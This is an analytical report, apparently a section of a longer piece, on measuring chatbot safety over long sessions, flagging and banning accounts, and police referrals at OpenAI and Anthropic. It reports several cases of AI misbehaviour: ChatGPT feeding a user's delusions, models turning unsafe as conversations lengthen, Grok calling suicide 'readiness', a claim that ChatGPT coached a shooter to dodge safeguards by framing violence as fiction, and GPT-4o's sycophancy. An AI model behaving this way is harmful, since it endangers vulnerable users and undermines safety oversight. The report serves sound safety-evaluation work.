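Average scores can also hide failures late in a session. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scored OpenAI models on how well they recognised a crisis in each exchange. In a simulated conversation with a lonely retiree who becomes dependent on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score fell from 10.0 in the first exchange to 4.0 in the eighth, while GPT-5-mini's stayed at 9.87. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scored each reply with only the preceding user message as context.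 On average, these scores closely tracked scores for whole conversations, but the method can't show how earlier messages change the meaning of a later one.

### Measures for a whole session

Suppose a check scores the risk of every exchange and counts a response as unsafe above a threshold of 0.8. The operator can then calculate six measures:

- **Turn of first unsafe response:** the position of the first exchange above the threshold.
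- **Session failure rate:** the share of sessions with at least one unsafe response.
- **Highest score:** the score of the riskiest exchange so far.
- **Accumulated score:** the sum of all scores so far.
- **Slope:** the average change in score per turn, from a straight line fitted to the scores.
- **Recovery rate:** the share of sessions in which the model responds safely after a warning sign or an unsafe response.

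Three invented sessions of six turns show how much the choice matters.

| Session | Scores | First unsafe turn | Highest | Accumulated | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | none | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | none | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0 |

Session A has the highest single score, B the steepest slope and C the highest accumulated score. A check on single exchanges would flag only A, which recovered immediately. Session B is the clearest case of escalation, but none of its exchanges crosses the threshold. Session C's accumulated score could come from a long discussion of a sad novel.

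The slope means little in a short session, where one odd score at the end can determine it. The accumulated score is less reliable in long sessions, because it keeps growing as long as scores are above zero. Its threshold, like those tuned on WildChat, can also fail on different traffic. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested two detectors that track risk across a conversation. With a threshold set on one dataset, the first detector flagged all 120 harmless conversations in a sample. With thresholds set on two versions of another dataset, it flagged none of about 1,000 harmless conversations, while the second detector flagged 11.6% or 20% of them, depending on the version.

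A single safety flag could easily be a false positive, but a long series of flags in one session deserves a reviewer's attention. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed a conversation of over a million words in which ChatGPT fed a man's delusions for nearly a month. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

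Operators should also score the user's messages separately from the model's responses, because a user's distress can rise during a session without the responses becoming less safe, and vice versa.

### Constant and rising failure rates

Long sessions have more failures even if the model never gets worse. If each response has a probability h of being unsafe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe response in T turns is

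**1 − (1 − h)^T**

With h at 0.5%, the chance is 4.9% in 10 turns, 22% in 50 and 63% in 200. An operator that found unsafe responses in 5% of its short sessions and 22% of its long ones would therefore have no evidence that the safeguards had weakened.

To find out whether they had, the operator needs the failure rate at each turn among sessions that are still running and have had no unsafe response so far:

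**h(t) = d(t) / n(t)**

Here n(t) is the number of such sessions that reach turn t, and d(t) is the number that have their first unsafe response at that turn. Statisticians call this rate the hazard. In the following table, one model has a constant rate of 0.5%, while the other's rate starts at 0.02% and rises by 0.02 percentage points every turn.

| | Constant rate | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate at turn 1 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
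| Failure rate at turn 50 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Sessions with a failure by turn 10 | 4.9% | 1.1% |
| Sessions with a failure by turn 50 | 22% | 23% |

The two models look almost the same over 50 turns. But the second is much safer in short conversations, which most tests before release would measure, and twice as likely as the first to fail at turn 50 itself.

Unsafe responses, like false flags, tend to cluster. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined 6,237 chatbot responses from 705 conversations for signs of psychological risk and found that a sign detected in one response was more likely than usual to appear in the next. If 0.5% of responses are unsafe and they come in runs of five, about 5% of 50-turn sessions contain an unsafe response, compared with 22% if they occurred independently. An operator should therefore count affected sessions directly instead of calculating the number from the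 rate per response.

The hazard can also fall. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested language models in 4,000 three-turn medical conversations with users who said they intended to treat themselves. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe response, 53.7% had an unsafe one at the second turn. Of the 1,350 that still had none, 16.6% had one at the third. The conversations in which a model was easiest to persuade probably failed first, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models became more careful. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe response at the second turn, only 495 (about 20%) returned to a safe one at the third.

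### Sessions that end early

Most sessions end without a failure, and many end quickly. If 10,000 sessions reach turn 10 but only 1,000 reach turn 30, and the failure rate stays at 0.5% per turn, about 48 sessions will have their first unsafe response at turn 10 and about 4 at turn 30. Dividing both numbers by 10,000 would make the model look about eleven times as safe at turn 30 as at turn 10.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which comes from medical survival studies, avoids this mistake. It multiplies the chances of getting through each turn:

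**S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) · (1 − d₂/n₂) · … · (1 − dₜ/nₜ)**

S(t) is the estimated share of sessions that would still have no unsafe response after turn t if none ended early. A session that ends safely at turn 12 counts in the first twelve denominators and then drops out. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses this estimator for test dialogues of up to ten turns, and counts a dialogue as failed at the first response that scores below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3.

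The estimator assumes that sessions that end would have had the same risk as those that continue, which is doubtful for conversations about self-harm. Suppose 9,000 ordinary sessions end after 10 turns and have a failure rate of 0.1% per turn, while 1,000 sessions with people in distress last 50 turns and have a rate of 1%. The overall failure rate is about 0.19% at turn 5 and 1% at turn 30. Risk appears to rise fivefold, although it is constant for every user. Safeguards can produce the opposite bias. If a filter ends the most dangerous sessions before the model gives an unsafe response, the model will look safer at later turns.

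Comparing sessions with similar risk at the start removes some of this bias. A test with simulated users can remove more of it by making every conversation equally long, but the content usually changes as each conversation goes on. The retiree in the earlier example gave new signs of dependence and isolation over the conversation, so GPT-4o's decline was partly a response to harder messages. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) kept the user's harmful goal fixed and still found that safe responses became less common. It attributes the decline to the user's persistence and doesn't claim to isolate the effect of the number of turns.

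### OpenAI's figures for long conversations

OpenAI has published three kinds of results on long conversations, which can't be combined into a single series. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI based the set on real situations and selected conversations in which models were likely to fail, so the result doesn't measure how often the models fail for ordinary users.

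Later tests specify the unit. OpenAI simulates a difficult user who reacts to the model's answers, and reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (a developer's safety report on a model) from August 2026, gives these results for self-harm:

| Model | Messages that comply |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 83.9% |
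| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August release | 90.1% |

The share of messages that broke the policies tripled between the last two rows, from 3.3% to 9.9%, and OpenAI calls the increase statistically significant. But like any rate per request, these shares don't show how many sessions were affected. If every simulated conversation had 20 responses, a 3.3% failure rate per message could mean that 3.3% of conversations had failures in every response, or that 66% had one failure each. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of conversations with a failure would be between 9.9% and 100%. One bad answer may matter more to a person in crisis than nineteen good ones, so OpenAI should also publish the share of sessions with at least one failure.

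OpenAI did not see an increase in undesirable responses when it tried GPT-5.6 Sol on real users, and said it would investigate the disagreement. The live test may have been too small to detect an increase. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) warns that such measurements have wide error bars because undesired responses are extremely rare and the tests are relatively small. For example, if 1 response in 100,000 is undesired, a test with a million responses per model would produce about 10 undesired responses from the old model on average. Even if the new model doubled the rate, the test would miss the change about half the time.

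The tests also differ in who writes the earlier part of the conversation. In the GPT-5.1 addendum, OpenAI describes long test conversations that already contain bad answers from past models. These mostly measure whether the model can recover and give a good answer after bad ones. To estimate failure rates in something closer to real traffic, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking and had GPT-5.5 rewrite only the last response. This method misses escalation that GPT-5.5's own earlier answers would have caused. Tests with simulated users can reveal it, because each answer affects what comes next.

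In October 2026, OpenAI reported that newer models followed its policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays these figures from *The Wall Street Journal* but doesn't identify the models, so the 99% can't simply be added to the table.

### The gains of May 2026

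The third kind of result is a percentage improvement. OpenAI's post *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 14, 2026) describes new training to help ChatGPT notice warning signs that emerge gradually. The tests measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. OpenAI did not publish the rates before or after the change, and it isn't clear whether "improved by 50%" means a relative increase or a gain of 50 percentage points. Because the rate can't exceed 100%, each reported gain still limits how high the earlier rate could have been.

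| Test | Reported gain | Highest possible earlier rate, if the gain is relative | If it is in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 48% |

Before the update, the model failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the long tests on suicide and self-harm. This was about seven months after OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations. The two results are compatible because a model can be good at refusing explicit requests and still miss a risk that emerges gradually. The October test included users who asked for instructions for self-harm, whereas the May test used conversations in which the risk became clear only over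 time.

The size of the remaining problem is unknown, because a relative gain of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The post also gives no rate for live traffic, so it doesn't show how many real conversations the update improved.

### The same warning signs in one message or spread out

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this difficulty independently in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*. They worked with three mental health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. Each scenario used the same 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks and included five warning signs, such as poor sleep and withdrawal from friends. The researchers put either all five in the last message or one each in turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Two of the support workers decided what response each case required, from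 gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task.

| Model | Met the standard, signs in one message | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

Both versions have the same number of turns, so length doesn't explain the drop. The drop suggests that most of the models respond to the latest message and give too little weight to earlier ones. The support workers almost never lowered their expectations when the signs were spread out.

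GPT-5.5's last reply met the standard in 3% of these conversations but at least suggested getting support in 71%. The standard usually required more than a suggestion. Peart and colleagues classified only the reply at turn 21, so a model that had urged the user to see a doctor at turn 16 and didn't repeat the advice would fall short. They tested the models through a programming interface, without the extra classifiers and memory that ChatGPT uses. They used a Claude model as the judge, although its classifications agreed closely with a researcher's on 80 replies.

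Some models stay low-risk even in much longer conversations. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* describes a study in which psychologists and psychiatrists simulated a user whose delusions grew over 116 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant stayed low-risk, while GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast did not. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports on over 50,000 simulated conversations run by Transluce, a non-profit research group. Transluce found that current models almost never explicitly encourage suicide, but they often still help when a user asks for fiction or role-play about the user's own death, a request that looks like any other writing task when judged alone.

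### Detection from single messages and from whole conversations

An operator can run the same detector on each message separately or on the conversation so far. Studies that compare the two mostly use conversations in which someone tries to get forbidden help from a model, so the error rates they report may not apply to conversations about self-harm.

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) flagged a conversation if any turn crossed the threshold. Adding the user's earlier messages reduced false positives from 51.2% to 22.0% of harmless conversations, and misses from 6.3% to 4.2% of harmful ones. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations, in which case the earlier messages would have prevented 24 false positives but only three misses.

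Judging a whole conversation at once doesn't always reduce both missed harm and false flags. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) used 2,400 conversations to test a detector trained only on single messages. In one configuration, judging each turn separately flagged 88.3% of harmful conversations but also 86.2% of harmless ones, so a flag carried almost no information. Judging the whole conversation at once flagged fewer of the harmful conversations (76.8%) and fewer of the harmless ones (59.3%), which is better but still far too many false flags for live use.

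*PsychoPass* (2026) compared Llama Guard 4, a content classifier, with a simple classifier based on how a conversation develops. The simple classifier had found 64% of harmful conversations after five turns and 72% after six, against 16% and 24% for Llama Guard. At six turns, Llama Guard's flags were right more often (42% against 32%), so part of the difference comes from its stricter threshold. But the simple classifier also did better on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. It ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one about 70% of the time, against 58% for Llama Guard.

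Recall over whole conversations doesn't show whether a flag came in time. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested two small classifiers on 500 artificial five-turn conversations. One flagged all of them, half by the second turn. The other flagged 96%, but it would have missed 71% if the conversations had stopped one turn earlier. The first classifier's perfect score is partly due to the template the conversations followed, which made them easy to recognise.

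For self-harm, the natural reference point is when a clinician would have noticed the risk. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) measures the difference between the turn where a classifier first flags risk and the turn where the first clinician does. If the clinician flags it at turn 6 and the classifier at turn 14, the classifier is eight turns late. Operators should report the distribution of this lag along with recall, because a short average lag can hide a few sessions with very long delays.

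### Safety summaries between sessions

A warning sign can also appear in one conversation and a related request in the next. In the May 2026 post, OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT uses a summary only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time. The gains of 39% and 52% across conversations were for GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time.

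In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. If the scale starts at 1, the factuality average could mean that most summaries had a small inaccuracy, or that one in six got the lowest possible score and the rest were perfect. A false summary can do more damage than a false flag on one message because it carries over into later conversations. It might, for example, attribute a fictional character's suicidal thoughts to the novelist. OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between everyday responses with and without summaries, but a test on ordinary chats would barely reflect the effect on the few users with false summaries.

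Keeping notes for longer lets OpenAI connect warning signs that are further apart, but it reduces users' privacy. If OpenAI wrote the same number of notes every week and kept them for ten weeks instead of one, it would hold ten times as many sensitive notes at any time. Privacy already limits how OpenAI responds to signs of self-harm. In August 2025, the company said it might refer imminent threats against other people to the police but was not referring self-harm cases, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

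ChatGPT's alerts to parents show how relying on conversation history could delay a response. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media and technology for families, tested the teen version of ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders led to only a handful of alerts. Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* adds that alerts came only on much older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI disputes the findings and says most of the testing may have taken place before parental controls were fully active. If the alerts depend on weeks of history, they would work poorly for a teenager whose first conversation about suicide happens during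 a crisis.

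## Counting affected and offending users at OpenAI and Anthropic

An operator that links sessions to one person, as OpenAI does for its safety summaries, can count users as well as conversations. It might want to know how many users are at risk, which requires only a total, or to identify the users who misuse the model. Identifying them leads to warnings, bans and occasionally a call to the police, so a wrong label can seriously harm a user.

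### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT's weekly users and the share of messages that showed each of three kinds of mental health risk.

| Sign of risk | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

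Among every million weekly ChatGPT users, these shares correspond to 700 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1,500 in each of the other groups. Some people belong to more than one group, so the total is between 1,500 and 3,700.

The suicide row uses a stricter criterion for users than for messages. It counts users only if a conversation includes explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, but it counts messages even if the indicators are implicit or the message expresses suicidal thoughts without a plan. OpenAI calls all six figures initial estimates that "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and user population change.

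OpenAI's weekly estimates are also hard to compare with surveys that cover a whole year. The share of users who show signs of suicidal planning over a year could be anywhere from about 0.15%, if the same people do so every week, to almost 8% of those who use ChatGPT all year, if different people do so each week. According to Platformer, a technology newsletter, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure covers a whole year and includes people who told no one, so the fact that it is higher than OpenAI's doesn't mean ChatGPT's users are at lower risk than other people.

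### Why the shares of users and messages differ

If every message were equally likely to show a sign of risk, the formula for the share of long sessions with an unsafe response would also give the share of affected users. If we assume each user sends 20 messages a week, OpenAI's 0.05% of messages would affect about 1% of users. OpenAI's estimate of the share of affected users is less than a sixth of that, which suggests that a small group sends most of the worrying messages. The average number of worrying messages per affected user is the share of messages times 20, divided by OpenAI's share of affected users.

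| Sign of risk | Users affected if risk were spread evenly | OpenAI's estimate | Worrying messages per affected user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.20% | 0.07% | 2.9 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 1.0% | 0.15% | 6.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.60% | 0.15% | 4.0 |

The 6.7 is probably too high, because some of the messages come from users who had suicidal thoughts but met no criterion for planning or intent. The other two rows don't have this problem, and they suggest concentration as long as users send more than about seven messages a week on average.

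Some users must have a higher share of worrying messages than others, because heavy use alone can't explain the gap. When worrying messages are this rare, a user's chance of sending one grows almost in proportion to the number of messages they send, so one user with 200 messages adds about as much to the total as ten users with 20 each.

False positives distort the user figure more than the message figure. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some of them to get useful recall. Suppose its check wrongly marks 1 message in 100,000 as a sign of psychosis or mania, and one marked message is enough to count the user. These errors would make up a tenth of the 0.01% of messages marked. If each user sends 20 messages a week, the errors would be scattered over about 0.02% of users, more than a quarter of the 0.07% counted.

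The share of worrying messages can also mislead. If people sent twice as many messages about homework and code, it would fall by half, even though just as many people would be at risk. The number of users is more useful for planning crisis support, while the number of messages measures how often the model has to respond well.

### How harmless users collect flags

An operator looking for people who misuse its model usually starts by counting flags per account, but harmless users accumulate false positives too. The following table uses an assumed false positive rate of 0.05%, equal to the flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported for Anthropic's newest classifier system.

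| Harmless requests sent | Expected false flags | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 99% | 88% |

A rule that suspends accounts after three flags would almost never affect an occasional user. It would suspend most harmless users who send 10,000 requests, which a programmer using a coding agent can do quickly. Raising the limit to ten flags only delays these suspensions, because the count never goes down.

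Rules of this kind are in use or planned. Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy among its reasons for banning accounts. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence. It may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. Counting chats instead of requests means ten flagged requests in one chat count only once. But a crime novelist who starts a new chat for every chapter could still reach the limit.

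### Rules based on rates, severity and recency

Four invented accounts show how the choice of rule determines who gets a reviewer's attention. Severity runs from 1 to 10.

| Account | Requests | Flags | Flags per 1,000 requests | Highest severity | Latest flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless programmer | 10,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | Yesterday |
| Scammer with a new account | 100 | 5 | 50 | 5 | Yesterday |
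| Person planning an attack | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 10 | Yesterday |
| Former scammer | 2,000 | 6 | 3 | 5 | A year ago |

A limit of three flags selects everyone except the person planning an attack. A limit of 10 flags per 1,000 requests selects only the new scammer, while a severity limit of 8 selects only the planner. If the operator counts only flags from the past month, the three-flag limit no longer selects the former scammer.

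Flag rates protect heavy users but can be unfair to light ones, since one false flag in 20 requests is a rate of 50 per 1,000. Offenders can also lower their rate by sending many harmless requests. If recall were 90%, someone who hid 30 harmful requests among 10,000 harmless ones would get about 32 flags, or 3.2 per 1,000 requests.

Comparing an account's flags with the number expected from its volume solves both problems. The programmer has the expected five flags, and 56% of harmless users with that volume would have at least five. The new scammer also has five, but the expected number is 0.05, and a harmless user with that volume would have about a 1 in 400 million chance of getting at least five. The diluted account also stands out, with 32 flags when about five would be normal. But false flags probably cluster on certain harmless users, so an unexpectedly high count should lead to a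 review rather than an automatic ban.

Severity has to override all of these calculations, because one credible plan to kill someone deserves attention in an account with no other flags. For less serious flags, an operator can reduce the weight of old ones:

**account score = Σ severity · 2^(−age / half-life)**

With a half-life of 30 days, a flag counts half as much after a month and an eighth as much after three. If the programmer sends 100 harmless requests a day, the account collects about 18 false flags in a year, but their combined weight levels off at about 2.2 times that of one new flag. The disadvantage is that people who misuse the model can also lower their scores by waiting.

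### A risk score for accounts at Anthropic

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic scores accounts involved in malicious cyber activity from 0 to 100. The score combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. It covers a user's activity in the Claude app, the coding tool Claude Code and the API, so an attacker can't lower the score by splitting work among them.

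Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such components, but Anthropic adds them. Suppose an inexperienced user accidentally gets a coding agent to produce a self-spreading attack program. On a scale from 0 to 1, the threat profile might be 0, the model's contribution 0.9 and the impact 0.6. Multiplying them gives 0, while an equally weighted sum gives 50 out of 100. The higher score is useful for deciding what to investigate first, but it would be a poor reason to ban this user, who meant no harm.

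Guru and colleagues applied the score to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They mapped each account's activity to a public catalogue of attack techniques. The number of techniques an account used explained only about 7% of the variation in scores. The highest-scoring attacker, who ran a largely autonomous espionage campaign, used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. Lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network, was the best single indicator of high risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

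The sample contains only banned accounts, so it can't show how often harmless security professionals would get a high score. It also can't show how common cyber misuse is, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyse. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers' behaviour changed, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

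### Accounts are not people

One person or company can have many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. According to TechInformed, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* reports a later count of 151 million exchanges from just over 3,500 accounts between May and July 2026.

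The average account had about 670 exchanges in the first count and about 43,000 in the second. An operator that counted only offending accounts would see an 85% drop, although exchanges had risen ninefold. The first count also included 8,000 times as many accounts as accused companies.

To count people, an operator has to link each person's accounts through information such as payment details, devices or phone numbers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that a ban may extend to a user's other accounts and that the company tries to stop banned users from opening new ones. If an operator mistakenly links the accounts of two people, such as siblings who share a laptop, a ban on one could lock out the other. Linking accounts more reliably requires collecting more personal information about all users, the great majority of whom have done nothing wrong.

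### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans every six months. The latest figures are from *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated in July. The earlier ones are from the January 2026 edition, *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025). The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals | Reversals per 1,000 bans |
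|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic's bans may have become less accurate, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. In either case, the 42,000 reversals are close to a lower bound on wrongful bans, since only about 3 or 4 in 100 banned users appeal. If 10.6% of all bans were wrong, there would be 1.2 million wrongful bans. The true number is probably lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but the published figures can't narrow the range much.

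The number of bans measures enforcement and, like the number of flags, can change while the prevalence of misuse stays the same. If Anthropic caught twice the share of the same offenders, bans would roughly double with no change in misuse. A banned user who opens five new accounts can also add five more bans.

Anthropic also counts bans for reasons that have little to do with harmful requests. By January 2026, it had expanded its description of a violation to cover the terms of service and the list of supported countries as well as the usage policy. An ordinary user banned for being in an unsupported country therefore counts the same as someone who tried to build a weapon, and Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason. The broader description already applied to the 1.45 million bans of late 2025, so it can't by itself explain the later jump in bans.

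A grey market may be part of the explanation. Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) describes intermediaries who sell access to Claude and constantly replace banned accounts. It also cites an unusual measure of violations from Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, the share of revenue that came from customers whom Anthropic later found in breach of its rules. That share was 5–7% from January to September 2026, or $1.66–2.33 billion by Vedomosti's calculation. It gives more weight to heavy users than a count of accounts does, but it leaves out violators whom Anthropic hadn't found.

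Descriptions of individual cases don't fill the gap. Anthropic (2026) says in its September threat report that the cases it publishes "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found.

Future appeal figures may be hard to compare with these because, since July 8, 2026, Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity or age. The company presented this as a way to let people with flagged accounts appeal. According to NDTV's *Why Anthropic May Ask You For Your Government ID, Biometric Data*, the checks can involve a government ID and a facial scan. They could help reviewers recognise repeat offenders, but they could also discourage innocent people from appealing. One security expert told NDTV that such collections of sensitive data create new risks.

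OpenAI's nearest equivalent, *Trust & transparency*, gives no total for bans or appeals. It lists 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2026. Anthropic made 15,079. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from matching uploads against known images, so its count depends heavily on which images are already in the database. Anthropic's figure for the previous six months was 5,005, but it counted pieces of content instead of reports, so the number of reports didn't necessarily triple.

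### The account banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports that the victims were her mother, her half-brother, five students and an educator. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

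An automated system had flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's descriptions of gun violence, and about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police, according to anonymous sources in *The Wall Street Journal* relayed by Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral. It decided that the activity didn't meet the standard of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company contacted the police only after the shooting.

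OpenAI found her second account only after the police had released her name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. A ban ends the operator's view of a user unless the operator can recognise the person's next account. The June decision would therefore look like a success in a table of bans, even though she had opened another account. A score with a 30-day half-life would have had the same problem, because the June flags would have lost more than 99% of their weight by February.

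Banning a user and alerting the police require different thresholds because a mistaken police report does more harm than a mistaken ban. A wrongly banned user loses a service and can appeal, but nobody can undo a police visit. Suppose that 1,000 users a year describe violence seriously enough for a ban, and two of them later attack someone. Under a strict standard, a company might refer 10 users to the police, including one of the two attackers. Under a looser standard, it might refer 110, including both. The company would then report one more attacker, along with 99 more people who would never have attacked anyone.

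The safety argument is that preventing a mass shooting justifies 99 unnecessary reports. Users may not reveal a target, a weapon and a date, so a standard that requires an imminent threat will miss some attackers. Police may also know things the operator doesn't. In Tumbler Ridge, they had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and a report from OpenAI might have changed how they saw those visits. Referrals have also led to convictions. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, citing the German newspaper *Bild*, describes a man who told ChatGPT he planned to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and a court later gave him eight years' probation.

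The privacy argument is that the 99 people matter too. OpenAI notes that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. Some people write about violence because their own thoughts frighten them, and they may stop seeking help if they expect to be reported. Police may also receive a misleading record. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian man whom authorities held for 54 days over alleged plans to kill his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says OpenAI provided his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

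OpenAI's staff were similarly divided. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, also based on *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that investigators wanted to alert police far more often than the then-typical 15 to 30 times a year, while the legal team argued for more privacy. In one disputed case, a Texas teenager role-played shooting up his school and uploaded a map of it. OpenAI didn't report him, and employees know of no violence by him since.

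Neither case shows where the threshold should be. The 2025 standard missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but we don't know how many harmless people would have been reported to the police under a standard loose enough to catch her. The Texas case became known because employees objected, and other decisions not to report may never become public. Later accounts of the shooter's chats don't settle where the threshold should be either. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) covers a magazine's claim that ChatGPT told her to present violent scenarios as fiction to avoid its safeguards, but the magazine didn't describe its sources.

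OpenAI has since given more weight to safety. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, and the company says it would refer the same account to them today. By April 2026, its referral criteria allowed for users who don't explicitly discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September over its failure to alert the police, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*.

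OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. If the earlier estimate of 15 to 30 a year is right, the pace has risen at least 25-fold. Most of that increase probably reflects the new criteria rather than a rise in violent users. Rijo notes that OpenAI didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or how many users they came from. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't committed to specific metrics. To judge the referral threshold, outsiders would need to know how many cases reviewers considered, how many they referred, and how many of those the police found credible. They would also need to know how many users attacked someone after OpenAI decided not to refer them.

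## Changes in behaviour between model versions, from GPT-4o to GPT-5

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to please users against their own interest. OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days later.

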